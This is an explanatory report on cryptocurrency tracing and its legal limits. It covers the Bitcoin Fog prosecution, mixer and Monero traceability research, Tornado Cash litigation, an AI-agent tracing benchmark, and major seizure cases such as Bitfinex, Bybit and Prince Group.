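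*United States v. Sterlingov* was a demanding test of these standards. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to break the link between payer and payee. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Roman Sterlingov helped run it from 2011 to 2021. Prosecutors said it had processed about $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to darknet markets. Sterlingov, a Swedish citizen, was arrested at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. He says he used Bitcoin Fog but never operated it.

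The government's experts used Reactor, a Chainalysis program, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog. Reactor uses the multi-input heuristic, which anyone can repeat on the public ledger. It also looks for technical patterns that Chainalysis itself has identified as peculiar to one service, such as transaction sizes or time-lock settings. It draws on outside information too, including leaked data and addresses shared by exchanges.

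Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science" with no peer review and no known error rate. Their expert, who worked for a rival tracing company, accepted that the multi-input heuristic was highly reliable but called the pattern matching error-prone. The expert also argued that Chainalysis's attributions were unverifiable and that no standards body oversaw the industry (Fortune, 2024). Mastercard, which owned the rival company, then withdrew the testimony, telling the court that the expert's own data was "unverifiable and unauditable".

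Judge Randolph Moss heard the experts in the summer of 2023 and explained his decision to admit the evidence in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), dated 29 February. He agreed with the defence that some of Reactor's methods had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of its errors. Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis testified that she knew of no false positives and that Reactor was more likely to leave an address out than to include one wrongly. But without a central record of errors, she might not have heard about any that occurred.

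Moss also had several direct checks to consider, some more informative than others. In one, undercover FBI agents sent money through Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had identified four of them. Because all five addresses were genuine, this check tests how many of Bitcoin Fog's addresses Reactor finds, but not how many it wrongly includes.

A better check came from a cooperating defendant, who reviewed a set of clustered addresses. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports that the clustering was 99.9146% accurate. If the same rate held for Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would belong to somebody else. That would barely change an estimate of the mixer's size, but it could matter a great deal to the owner of one of those addresses. The figure also depends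 on one person's review, and clustering works much better on some services than on others.

The best evidence of Reactor's accuracy could have come from exchanges' replies to subpoenas. When Reactor attributes an address to an exchange, investigators often subpoena the exchange, and the reply shows whether the attribution was right. Luke Scholl, an FBI tracing analyst, said that the replies consistently agreed with Reactor. By counting the matches and mismatches, the government could have given the court an error rate, at least for exchanges. Mixers are harder to test this way because their operators are unlikely to answer.

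The defence's evidence also helped the government. Its expert had largely reproduced Reactor's results, and Sterlingov acknowledged that the program had correctly linked his accounts to Bitcoin Fog. Moss added that anyone could check a cluster using the public ledger, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". This argument is strong for addresses that spend together, but weaker for patterns that the company identified privately.

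His answer to the criticism of those patterns was less convincing. Schwinger recounts that Moss doubted the defence expert partly because the expert's employer was developing its own pattern-matching method. But a competitor might do that because it thinks the idea is good and Chainalysis's version is poor.

Together, the checks make it likely that most of the 900,000 addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. They don't establish an error rate, and Moss did not say they did. He found that the testimony met the more-likely-than-not standard and left the defence free to challenge it in front of the jury.

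Other judges have had easier questions to answer. In *SEC v. Balina*, the defendant did not dispute which Ethereum address was his, so no clustering was needed to link him to it. In *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, the judge excluded an expert who could not name any specific tool he had used to review ledger transactions. That ruling concerned the witness's expertise and reveals little about how often tracing is wrong.

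### Who ran the mixer?

Even a perfect cluster would have shown only which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. The jury had to decide whether Sterlingov operated it, so the government needed other evidence. Money Laundering Watch mentions online forum posts, items found in his possession and an analysis of IP addresses. On 12 March 2024, the jury convicted him on all counts, and he was later sentenced to twelve and a half years. A senior investigator quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice put the financial sanctions at hundreds of millions of dollars.

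Some of the evidence linking Sterlingov to Bitcoin Fog came from the ledger. An account he had opened in his own name at Mt. Gox had sent 36 bitcoin to an outside wallet, which the FBI's chart labelled with a question mark. The government traced the money from that wallet through several more steps to Bitcoin Fog. An ordinary customer of the mixer could have left a similar trail. Prosecutors also said that payments from his accounts had gone, through a series of intermediate transactions, towards buying Bitcoin Fog's web domain, which is harder to explain as the behaviour of a customer.

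The IP evidence concerned logins to several online accounts, including Sterlingov's at Liberty Reserve, a digital currency service that has since closed. Someone had used the same IP address to log in to other accounts that did business with Bitcoin Fog, in some cases within a minute of a login to Sterlingov's. Once, a login to a Bitcoin Fog account fell between two logins to his. A government expert concluded that the same person was likely behind the logins. The defence replied that the address probably belonged to a VPN, which sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses.

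Sterlingov appealed on two main grounds, as Keely (2025) reported in *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*. He argued that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in Washington, D.C., where the trial took place, and that they had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence. At the hearing in May 2026, one of the three judges pressed the government on the word "likely". L33tz and Baydakova, in *Sterlingov Appeal*, an article critical of the prosecution, quote the judge as saying that the word needs a baseline, meaning some idea of how often such an overlap would happen by chance, which the judge had not found in the record.

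A baseline would depend on how many people shared the IP address and how many accounts the investigators had compared. Suppose the logins of two unrelated accounts have a one in 1,000 chance of overlapping this closely. An investigator who compares a suspect's account with 5,000 others should then expect five coincidental matches, while one who compares it with only five others should be surprised to find even one.

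The prosecutor answered that other evidence also pointed to Sterlingov. The government said that on the day he bought the domain name, somebody in Gothenburg logged in to an account associated with Bitcoin Fog. Sterlingov lived in Gothenburg, but so did roughly 600,000 other people, so the login can't identify him by itself. It becomes more persuasive when it agrees with separate evidence, such as the payments for the domain, as long as the two don't rest on the same assumption about who controlled an account.

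The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to Washington and had introduced "sufficiently reliable forensic evidence" linking him to the mixer. That link was the point on which the judge had questioned the IP testimony. Whether Reactor had put the right addresses in Bitcoin Fog's cluster is a separate question that hardly came up in the hearing as L33tz and Baydakova describe it, so the decision is weak support for any claim about how accurate clustering is. It also doesn't establish how often two strangers' logins would overlap in another case, which depends on how many people were using the IP address.

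## How did people hide on public ledgers, and how did analysts respond?

People who want to hide a payment on a public ledger can't delete it, so they try to make analysts misread it. Bitcoin users first paid services to exchange their coins for other people's, and later created joint transactions that were hard to interpret. Others switched to currencies whose ledgers reveal less, or moved their money from one ledger to another. Analysts often recovered part of the trail, sometimes years after the payment.

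### Mixers that hold the money

An analyst who follows coins forward assumes that each step continues the same person's trail. A custodial mixer breaks that assumption by pooling customers' deposits and paying each customer with coins that others deposited. Suppose the extortionist sends 2 bitcoin to a mixer, which later pays 1.95 bitcoin to the extortionist's new address. An analyst who follows the ransom through the pool will end up at a customer who had nothing to do with the extortion.

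Analysts therefore treat a mixer much as they treat an exchange. They cluster its addresses, stop following individual coins once they enter it, and look for payouts that match a deposit in size and time. A match is a good lead if only one payout fits, but close to useless if 200 do. Some mixers split a deposit into many smaller payouts, which makes matching harder.

A mixer's weak point is its operator, who takes in every deposit and sends every payout, and so can know which belong together. The U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) explains that American law already requires a mixer that takes custody of money to register, keep records and report suspicious activity. A mixer that complied could give investigators its customers' identities. If a mixer doesn't comply, its customers have to trust a stranger to return their money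 and keep no records. Its operators also risk prison, as the Bitcoin Fog conviction shows. Law360 reports that the appeals court upheld that conviction.

### Joint transactions

Strangers can also mix coins without handing them to anyone. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed this in 2013 under the name CoinJoin. Suppose three strangers hold 1.3, 1.1 and 1.7 bitcoin. Together they build one transaction with three outputs of 1 bitcoin each and three of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 (ignoring the fee). Each person signs only for their own input, so nobody can steal from the others.

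This breaks the multi-input heuristic, which would put all three strangers, with all their other addresses, in one cluster.

The equal outputs that protect the participants also make the transaction easy to recognise. Analysts can leave it out of their clustering, as Möser and Narayanan did with the joint transactions they could identify. They can also trace the three smaller outputs by subtraction, since only the person who put in 1.3 bitcoin should get 0.3 back. Each of the 1-bitcoin outputs could still belong to any of the three participants.

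How well the participants stay hidden depends on how they later spend their money. If the first person spends a 1-bitcoin output together with the 0.3, the analyst uses the multi-input heuristic to link the two and learns which of the equal outputs was theirs. Each of the other two people then hides among two candidates instead of three, even though they have done nothing. Much the same thing happened in Monero on a far larger scale.

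### Monero and its decoys

Monero is a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. Each Bitcoin input identifies the coin it spends, whereas a Monero input lists several coins, only one of which is being spent. The others are decoys that the payer's software picks from the ledger. The payer signs with a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds the key to one of the listed coins without revealing which.

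The network still has to stop people from spending a coin twice. Each input therefore includes a tag, called a key image, that only the real coin's secret key can produce. If the same tag appears again, the network rejects the payment. Monero also gives every payment a one-time address, so analysts can't cluster by address. Since 2017 it has hidden the amounts too.

For its first few years, Monero let users leave out the decoys to save on fees, and most did. Möser, Soska and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain*, found that 64% of all inputs up to 15 April 2017 had none. These inputs exposed their own coins, and they also exposed other people's. Vijayakumaran (2023), in *Analysis of CryptoNote Transaction Graphs Using the Dulmage-Mendelsohn Decomposition*, illustrates the problem with three inputs:

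| Input | Coins it lists | What an analyst can deduce |
|---|---|---|
| First | P1 | It spends P1 |
| Second | P1, P2 | P1 is already taken, so it spends P2 |
| Third | P1, P2, P3, P4 | It spends P3 or P4 |

The first input can expose the second even if the first reaches the ledger months later. In that case, the second payer could not have known that the decoy would fail. Monero's software made the problem worse by choosing decoys without checking whether they had visibly been spent.

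Möser and colleagues repeated this elimination across the whole ledger until it yielded nothing more. They identified the real coin with certainty in 63% of the 6.26 million inputs that had at least one decoy. Extra decoys helped, but less than a cautious user might expect. The method still exposed the real coin in about 26,600 of the 113,000 inputs with ten or more decoys.

The researchers also found a way to guess the real coin when elimination could not identify it. People tend to spend money soon after they get it, but the software picked many old coins as decoys, so the newest coin on the list was usually the real one. This held for 92% of the inputs they had already solved. That figure is too high for inputs in general, because elimination works best on lists with old decoys, where the guess is also most likely to be right. Using a simulation to correct for this, they estimated that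 the guess would be right for 80% of all inputs with decoys. When they made their own payments with version 0.10.3.1 of the software, the guess was right for 95% of coins spent after about half an hour, but only 42% of those spent after about a day. The 42% figure comes from just 12 payments.

Monero's developers kept changing the software, so each result applies only to payments from a certain period. In March 2016, the network began requiring at least two decoys. In December 2016, version 0.10.1 began choosing more recent decoys. Payments with hidden amounts, known as RingCT, became available in January 2017 and mandatory that September.

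| Payments | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two-decoy minimum (to March 2016) | Elimination | Solved 77% of inputs with decoys |
| After the minimum, before version 0.10.1 | Elimination | Solved 62% |
| Version 0.10.1, without RingCT (to April 2017) | Elimination | Solved 40% |
| RingCT (January 2017 to January 2022) | Elimination | Solved none |
| After the August 2022 upgrade, with 15 decoys | Best guess from the coins' ages | Right about 24% of the time |

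RingCT payments resist elimination because every input already needed decoys when RingCT was introduced, and a RingCT input can list only RingCT coins. The chain of deductions therefore has no place to start. Vijayakumaran also applied a stronger method, which earlier researchers had proved equivalent to checking every possible combination. RingCT payments still remained mostly untraceable, even with extra information from copies of the ledger.

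Those copies come from forks, in which a group continues the existing ledger as a separate currency. Anyone who owned a Monero coin before the fork owns one on each ledger afterward. If they spend both, the same key image appears on both ledgers, and the real coin has to be on both lists. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (2018) used this to raise the number of solved inputs from 25,256 (1.6%) to 73,321 (4.7%), out of about 1.57 million with decoys. The increase affects only people who spent their coins on both ledgers.

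Guessing the real coin from its age has worked for longer. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) notes that by 2023 every input had to list 16 coins, so a blind guess would be right one time in 16. An analyst who uses age can be right about one time in 4.2, according to the project's own announcement, Monero (2025). The software was still choosing decoys to match spending habits from Monero's first three years, which researchers had learned from the payments they solved, and habits had since changed. A Monero researcher known as Rucknium worked out how to estimate the new habits from the ledger, and so which of the 16 coins was most likely to be the real one. Monero Observer reports that better decoys would cut the success rate to 7.6%, or about one time in 13.

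With one-in-4.2 odds, an analyst guesses wrong about three times in four and rarely finds out which guesses were wrong. Errors also build up along a trail. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing five steps in a row correctly is about one in 1,300. By comparison, Meiklejohn and colleagues followed Bitcoin peeling chains for 100 steps. A Monero guess can still add weight to other evidence, for instance when an exchange's records show that a suspect withdrew the most likely coin an hour earlier.

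Monero's developers plan to replace the short lists with a proof that the coin being spent is among all the coins on the ledger, so an analyst would no longer have just 16 candidates to choose from. As of October 2026 the change had no activation date, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*.

Zcash, which launched in 2016, can hide the payer, the payee and the amount by using a mathematical proof that the payment is valid. But users can choose whether to shield a payment, and the ledger shows money entering and leaving the shielded pool. If someone puts in an unusual sum and the same sum comes out the next day, an analyst has a good clue that the two transfers are linked, without breaking the mathematics.

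Some exchanges have responded by refusing to handle such coins. *Анонимная криптовалюта Monero потеряла 13% на делистинге с крупной биржи*, a Russian news report from РБК Крипто, says that KuCoin followed another exchange, MEXC, in announcing that it would drop Monero. This leaves fewer places to exchange Monero for ordinary money, though it doesn't help anyone trace a Monero payment.

### Why a permanent record favours the analyst

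Because a payment stays on the ledger, analysts need only one method that works to trace it, even if they invent that method long after the payment was made.

AlphaBay, an online drug market, announced in August 2016 that it would accept Monero, and the number of Monero transactions rose by more than 80% in a day. Möser and colleagues estimate that the market accounted for about a quarter of daily Monero transactions at its peak. Its customers presumably chose Monero because Bitcoin was traceable. Less than a year later, researchers could identify the real coins in many of the payments from that period. They estimated that the weaknesses might affect more than 200,000 transactions between July 2016 and February 2017. Software updates protected later users but did not protect these transactions. The 2025 guessing method also works on past payments, back to August 2022.

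The advantage is limited because a new method can extract only information that the ledger already contains. Elimination finds almost nothing in RingCT payments, however long the analyst waits. Even when analysts work out which coin a Monero input spent, that doesn't reveal who spent it. In the attack that Möser and colleagues describe, the analyst uses the ledger to connect an exchange's withdrawal records with a merchant's deposit records. If the exchange has deleted its records by the time the method appears, the analyst may be able to trace the coins completely without identifying anyone.

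### Moving between ledgers

A Bitcoin transaction points back to the one that supplied its money, but only on the Bitcoin ledger. Someone who uses a service called a bridge to exchange bitcoin for a currency on another ledger leaves two trails, one ending where the bitcoin went in and the other beginning where the new currency came out. People can also swap currencies on the same ledger, and a method that follows only one kind of coin can't trace the money past the swap.

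To trace money through a bridge, analysts look for a deposit on one side and a payout of about the same value on the other soon afterwards. This is similar to how they match payments through mixers, but often easier, because many bridges are computer programs built to move money rather than hide it, and they record both halves of an exchange publicly. Repeated transfers make tracing harder, since at each step the analyst may lose the trail or start following somebody else's. According to the U.S. Treasury, North Korean hackers swap stolen coins, mix them, gather them in their own wallets, mix them again, and then bridge and swap them further before cashing out.

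The U.S. Treasury counted about $1.6 billion that had moved from mixers into more than 50 bridges since May 2020. More than $900 million of it went into a single bridge, which had faced criticism for not stopping North Korean swaps. So people do combine mixers with bridges, and analysts can see them do it. The figures don't show how much of the money was criminal, or how much of it anyone could trace after it left the bridges.

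### How well do AI agents follow stolen money?

Following money through swaps and splits takes many small searches, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, with about 5 million Ethereum transfers in total. The agent began each case with an average of 14 known transfers. It could look up an account's payments, inspect a transaction, or retrieve possible swaps and splits. After at most 50 rounds, it submitted a list of suspected laundering transfers, which the researchers compared with labels from two earlier studies of the same incidents.

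The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ran once per case. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted were in the labelled set (precision), and it found 60% of the transfers it should have found (recall). Its median precision was higher, at 95%.

The recall figure gives each incident equal weight, so it overstates the share of all labelled transfers that the agent found. The agent found less than 2% of the transfers in each of the Upbit and Bybit thefts and the PlusToken fraud, which were far larger than the other incidents. Across all 24 incidents, it found about 12,000 of 691,539 transfers, or 1.7%. It can reconstruct a modest theft fairly well, but for a very large one it finds only a small, mostly accurate sample. The limit of 50 rounds explains some of this shortfall, and a longer investigation might find more.

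The agent's mistakes differed from case to case. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 labelled transfers but submitted only six transfers, and the only correct one was the clue the researchers had supplied. In the Bitpoint case, it found nearly all the labelled transfers, but they made up only 49 of the 648 it listed. In the ATO case, fewer than 1% of the addresses in its answer appeared in the labelled transfers. If an investigator had sent subpoenas based on that list, most of the replies would probably have concerned uninvolved people.

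The labels aren't perfect either. Researchers made them from public reports, so an unlabelled transfer may still have been part of the laundering. Some omissions did no harm. In one case the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had moved no money.

Fu and colleagues also ran four OpenAI models on the Bybit case, three times each. Each model's average precision was between 87% and 95%. But Astra's answers included about half of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while the other three models' answers included less than 5%. High precision is therefore weak evidence that an agent has been thorough.

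### Tornado Cash and the law

Tornado Cash, a set of programs stored on the Ethereum ledger, brought mixing to Ethereum without a custodian. A user deposits a standard amount and can later withdraw it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the earlier deposits, without revealing which one. Analysts can still look for careless timing or for addresses used in both deposits and withdrawals, but no company holds the money or a list of customers, so investigators have nobody to subpoena. Similarly, when someone downloads and runs an open-weight model, no vendor has logs of its use.

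The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use it, and users sued. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had ruled against Richard Gratkowski, held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons, but the judges found that the programs at issue were not property because nobody could alter or control them, or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to crypto.jobs' *Treasury Report Signals Regulatory Shift on Crypto Mixers, Proposes New AML Framework*.

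The ruling did not protect the people who had built Tornado Cash. Prosecutors charged one of its developers, Roman Storm, in 2023, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him on those again. The Fifth Circuit had considered whether the government could sanction a program that runs by itself, while the jury considered what one person had done to build a business around it.

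The government also tried to regulate mixing through the businesses that handle funds before and after it. In October 2023 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed requiring American financial institutions to record and report transactions involving mixing. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) relied on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which allows special rules for transactions that raise serious concern about money laundering. The rule would have covered mixing with or without a custodian, because the duty fell on the institution rather than the mixer.

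The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, objected that institutions already had to report the suspicious transactions that FinCEN cared most about. It also argued that section 311 covers transactions within particular jurisdictions, not a whole class of transactions worldwide. The first objection has some force, but an exchange that has to report only suspicious transactions must first decide whether a customer who uses a mixer looks suspicious, and two exchanges may decide differently.

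FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal on 5 October 2026, together with an older one about wallets that people hold themselves. It said it had considered the public comments and was acting because of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and an effort to make rules for digital assets "fit-for-purpose". It did not say in its announcement that any particular objection was correct.

### Privacy and enforcement

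One argument for mixers is that an ordinary public ledger exposes people's finances. Anyone who pays a friend in bitcoin learns one of the friend's addresses and may be able to work out what else the friend owns and buys, which a bank customer would not accept. The U.S. Treasury itself lists lawful reasons to use a mixer, such as keeping personal wealth, business payments or charitable donations out of public view. Möser and colleagues add activists under oppressive governments, for whom being traced years later may be as dangerous as being traced today.

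The case for enforcement is that thieves use the same tools, and some steal enormous sums. The U.S. Treasury estimates that North Korea stole at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency from the start of 2024 to September 2025. The money helps pay for the country's weapons programmes. Enforcement also matters to victims who might recover their money if investigators could follow it.

Neither side can settle the matter by counting users. Möser and colleagues estimated that at most a quarter of Monero transactions were illicit. If that is right, a rule that treated every Monero user as a suspect would be wrong about most transactions. But a small share of transactions can cause much of the harm.

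A custodial mixer that keeps records hides payments from the public but lets a court trace them. This suits someone who wants privacy from neighbours and competitors, but it doesn't protect a dissident whose own government could demand the records. It also keeps all its users' records in one place, where a hacker could steal them. Now that the FinCEN proposal is gone, American exchanges have no separate duty to report mixing itself, but they must still report a deposit from a mixer if they have reason to think the money is criminal.

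## What has tracing achieved in arrests, seizures and recovered money?

When an exchange reports a suspicious deposit, investigators may learn where stolen money went but not who took it. Even if they identify the thief, they may be unable to make an arrest or repay the victim. Announcements about cryptocurrency cases often don't separate these four outcomes, although one can happen without the others. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice returned more than $680,000 in stolen cryptocurrency to the bankruptcy trustee of SafeMoon, a cryptocurrency company, without ever learning who the thief was. Prosecutors used civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, so they didn't need a defendant.

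"Recovered" can also mean frozen, seized or returned. A company that freezes coins stops the holder from moving them but doesn't settle who owns them. A government that seizes coins controls them, and becomes their legal owner if a court orders forfeiture, but the victim may still have received nothing. In November 2026 the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion that thieves had recently stolen from Binance, the world's largest exchange, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. The Justice Department put recoveries at $2.9 billion, but Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that this figure combines frozen, seized and returned assets. Binance replaced the stolen assets itself, so its customers did not have to wait for the courts.

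### Four large cases

| Case | Taken | Recovered | Time from theft to recovery | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | about 75 bitcoin | 63.7 bitcoin seized (85%) | one month | the FBI had the secret key |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 119,754 bitcoin | more than 94,000 bitcoin seized (over 78%) | five and a half years | agents found the keys in an online account |
| Bybit, 2025 | about $1.5 billion | $48.4 million recovered (3.2%) and $30.5 million frozen (2.0%) | figures after 17 months | exchanges and other companies cooperated |
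| Prince Group, 2025 | billions of dollars, according to prosecutors | 127,271 bitcoin in US custody, worth about $15 billion at filing | unknown | the government has not explained |

The first two recoveries were large because investigators obtained secret keys. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, shut down part of its system after a ransomware attack in May 2021. It paid about 75 bitcoin to a group called DarkSide and quickly told the FBI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, agents followed the payment through several transfers to an address with 63.7 bitcoin. The FBI already had that address's secret key, though the announcement does not reveal how. Tracing showed that the coins came from the ransom, which gave a judge grounds to approve the seizure. The FBI could use the key to take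 the coins without a company's help or an arrest.

The amount recovered seems to have depended on how the criminals divided the ransom. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the 85% recovered was exactly the share that Elliptic, a tracing company, believed had gone to the affiliate who carried out the attack. DarkSide, which supplied the software, would have received the other 15%. If Elliptic was right, the FBI had the key only to the affiliate's share.

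In the Bitfinex case, investigators could see most of the stolen money for years but could not seize it. A hacker broke into the exchange in August 2016 and sent 119,754 bitcoin to one wallet. More than 94,000 were still there in 2022. The other 25,000 or so had gone through accounts in false names, darknet markets and other currencies, and some ended up in accounts controlled by Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, in New York. Agents then searched the couple's online accounts under warrants, according to the IRS's *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency* (2022), and found the keys to the original wallet in files in one of Lichtenstein's accounts.

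Tracing the coins that had moved led agents to the suspects, whose files gave them access to the coins that had not moved. If Lichtenstein had kept the keys only on paper and hidden it well, agents might have made the same arrests but recovered far less. It also helped that he lived in New York, where American police could arrest him.

Percentages calculated in dollars would be misleading here because they would reflect the rise in bitcoin's price rather than better tracing. FinanceFeeds' *US Transfers Bitfinex Hack Bitcoin as Court Orders Return to Exchange* puts the value of the stolen coins at about $72 million in 2016. The coins that agents seized in 2022 were worth $3.6 billion, 50 times as much, even though more than a fifth of the original coins were missing.

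Repayment has taken longer than the investigation. A judge sentenced Lichtenstein to 60 months in prison in November 2024, according to the IRS's *Bitfinex hacker sentenced in money laundering conspiracy involving billions in stolen cryptocurrency* (2024). FinanceFeeds reports that he was free by January 2026, while the recovered bitcoin remained under government control. It also says a court had ordered the government to return the coins to Bitfinex, which plans to use them to redeem tokens it gave customers after the theft and to buy back another of its tokens.

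Some customers think the coins should go to them rather than to Bitfinex. Davis+Gilbert (2024), a law firm, notes that under Bitfinex's terms of service, the assets in the hacked wallets belonged to its customers. Bitfinex argued that it had suffered the harm directly. It had compensated customers with tokens, but those tokens had returned far less than the value of the stolen bitcoin. A customer who lost one bitcoin in 2016 may never get one bitcoin back, even if the exchange recovers the coins.

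### When investigators know the culprit but can't reach the money

Investigators named a culprit far sooner in the Bybit case than in the Bitfinex case, but they have recovered far less. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large exchange, on or about 21 February 2025. Five days later, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor and listed about 50 Ethereum addresses linked to the theft. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the group as part of North Korea's foreign intelligence service. Neither source names an individual hacker.

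The FBI didn't have the keys to these addresses, so it asked exchanges, bridges and other companies to block transactions from them. By then the hackers had turned some of the assets into bitcoin and spread them over thousands of addresses on several ledgers. Elliptic estimates that they laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reports that more than $868 million had "gone dark", meaning that the people following it could no longer trace it. That figure comes from Bybit's own bounty website.

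Bybit (2026) said in August 2026 that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians (companies that hold coins for others) had frozen another $30.5 million. Together, these amounts are about 5% of the loss. The figures are the company's own, but it has little reason to understate them.

Bybit has also sued North Korea in Washington. The judge granted a preliminary injunction that forbids the unknown people holding or moving the stolen assets to transfer them while the case continues. Exchanges that do business in the United States have more reason to obey it than hackers in North Korea. If a company has already frozen the coins, a court can award them without the hackers' cooperation. In March 2026, a federal judge gave the US government ownership of other frozen cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen (Mealey's, *Forfeiture Order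 Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’*, 2026). The judge issued a default judgment, which is allowed when the other side fails to respond.

### How a stablecoin issuer freezes money

Some cryptocurrencies are issued by a company that can stop payments. A stablecoin is a token whose price follows something else, usually the US dollar. The best-known are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. On Ethereum, each is a program that keeps a list of balances and gives its issuer special powers, unlike the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter.

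To freeze an address, the issuer sends the program a transaction that adds the address to a blocklist. The program then rejects any transfer of that stablecoin from the address. The holder still has the secret key and can see the balance, but can't spend it. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as a victim or a government agency. Nobody can freeze or reissue bitcoin this way, because it has no issuer.

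The freeze takes effect once the ledger includes the issuer's transaction, which usually takes less than a minute on Ethereum. Most of the delay comes earlier, while someone traces the money and persuades the issuer to act, and some issuers may want a court order first. A thief can swap stablecoins for ether or bitcoin within minutes, so even a one-day wait may be too long. Freezing works best when the thief hasn't noticed being watched or has too many tokens to swap quickly.

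An issuer may wrongly freeze the funds of an uninvolved holder, either because of a clustering error or because the holder unknowingly accepted stolen money. The holder can't undo the freeze on the ledger and has few other options. They can ask the issuer to reverse it, ask the agency that requested it to withdraw the request, or sue, possibly in a foreign country.

The holder is in a stronger position once the government goes to court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, anyone with a possible claim in the SafeMoon case could contest the forfeiture, and the government had to prove its case. If a company freezes tokens and no government seeks forfeiture, the holder gets no such hearing unless they sue.

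### The Prince Group bitcoin

The largest forfeiture action in American history is also the hardest to credit to tracing. Prosecutors accuse Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, of running at least ten compounds where trafficked workers were forced to defraud people online. Chen denies the charges. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the case in October 2025, he was at large, but the government already had 127,271 bitcoin that it said belonged to his criminal business.

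The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) traces about 61,230 of these coins, or 48%, to wallets that Chen allegedly controlled. Many were newly mined coins, issued as rewards for adding blocks. In one pattern, coins from a mining pool passed through 22 addresses before reaching a single address. Coins from an exchange passed through 27 addresses and reached that same address in similar amounts and at similar times. The FBI concluded that someone had moved the exchange coins this way to make them look like mining income.

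A newly mined coin has no previous owner, so nobody can use the ledger to trace it to a victim. Prosecutors say that Chen paid for the mining with money from fraud. Their evidence comes largely from people and company records. One alleged conspirator said that Prince Group was making more than $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and related crimes. Internal documents suggested that its lawful businesses brought in no more than several hundred million dollars a year. If both are right, lawful income could not have paid for everything the group did, but this does not link any particular coin to a particular victim.

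The complaint also doesn't explain how the government got the coins. It says only that they moved from Chen's wallets to other addresses and are now in US custody. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that in December 2020 someone took the coins, then worth about $3.5 billion, from LuBian, a mining business that prosecutors link to Chen. They didn't move again until June 2024, when they went to new wallets. Lawyers for Chen and LuBian say a hacker stole them, and a Chinese state agency has accused the United States of leading the hack. Tracing can't settle this because the ledger doesn't show who used the keys.

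Chen is out of reach of American courts for now, since Cambodia sent him to China in January 2026. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported in March 2026 that the Justice Department had quickly rejected many of the alleged victims' claims, in some cases because they had no specific evidence linking their losses to the seized coins. One of their lawyers spent a week in Cambodia interviewing former scam workers and found little of the documentation he needed.

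Some victims may be unable to claim the seized coins by tracing their own payments. ICIJ points out that several of the scams the complaint describes in most detail took place in 2021 and 2022, when the coins were already sitting untouched. Money stolen then can't have paid for coins that left LuBian in 2020. The government could still decide to compensate these victims from the seized coins.

Other claimants to the coins include Chen and people with court judgments against Iran for supporting terrorism. The judgment holders say LuBian mined in Iran with the regime's backing. The coins' value had fallen from about $15 billion to about $9 billion by March 2026. The case was still unresolved in late June, when the government asked the judge to make Chen and Prince Group answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026).

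### How do the seizures compare with the total?

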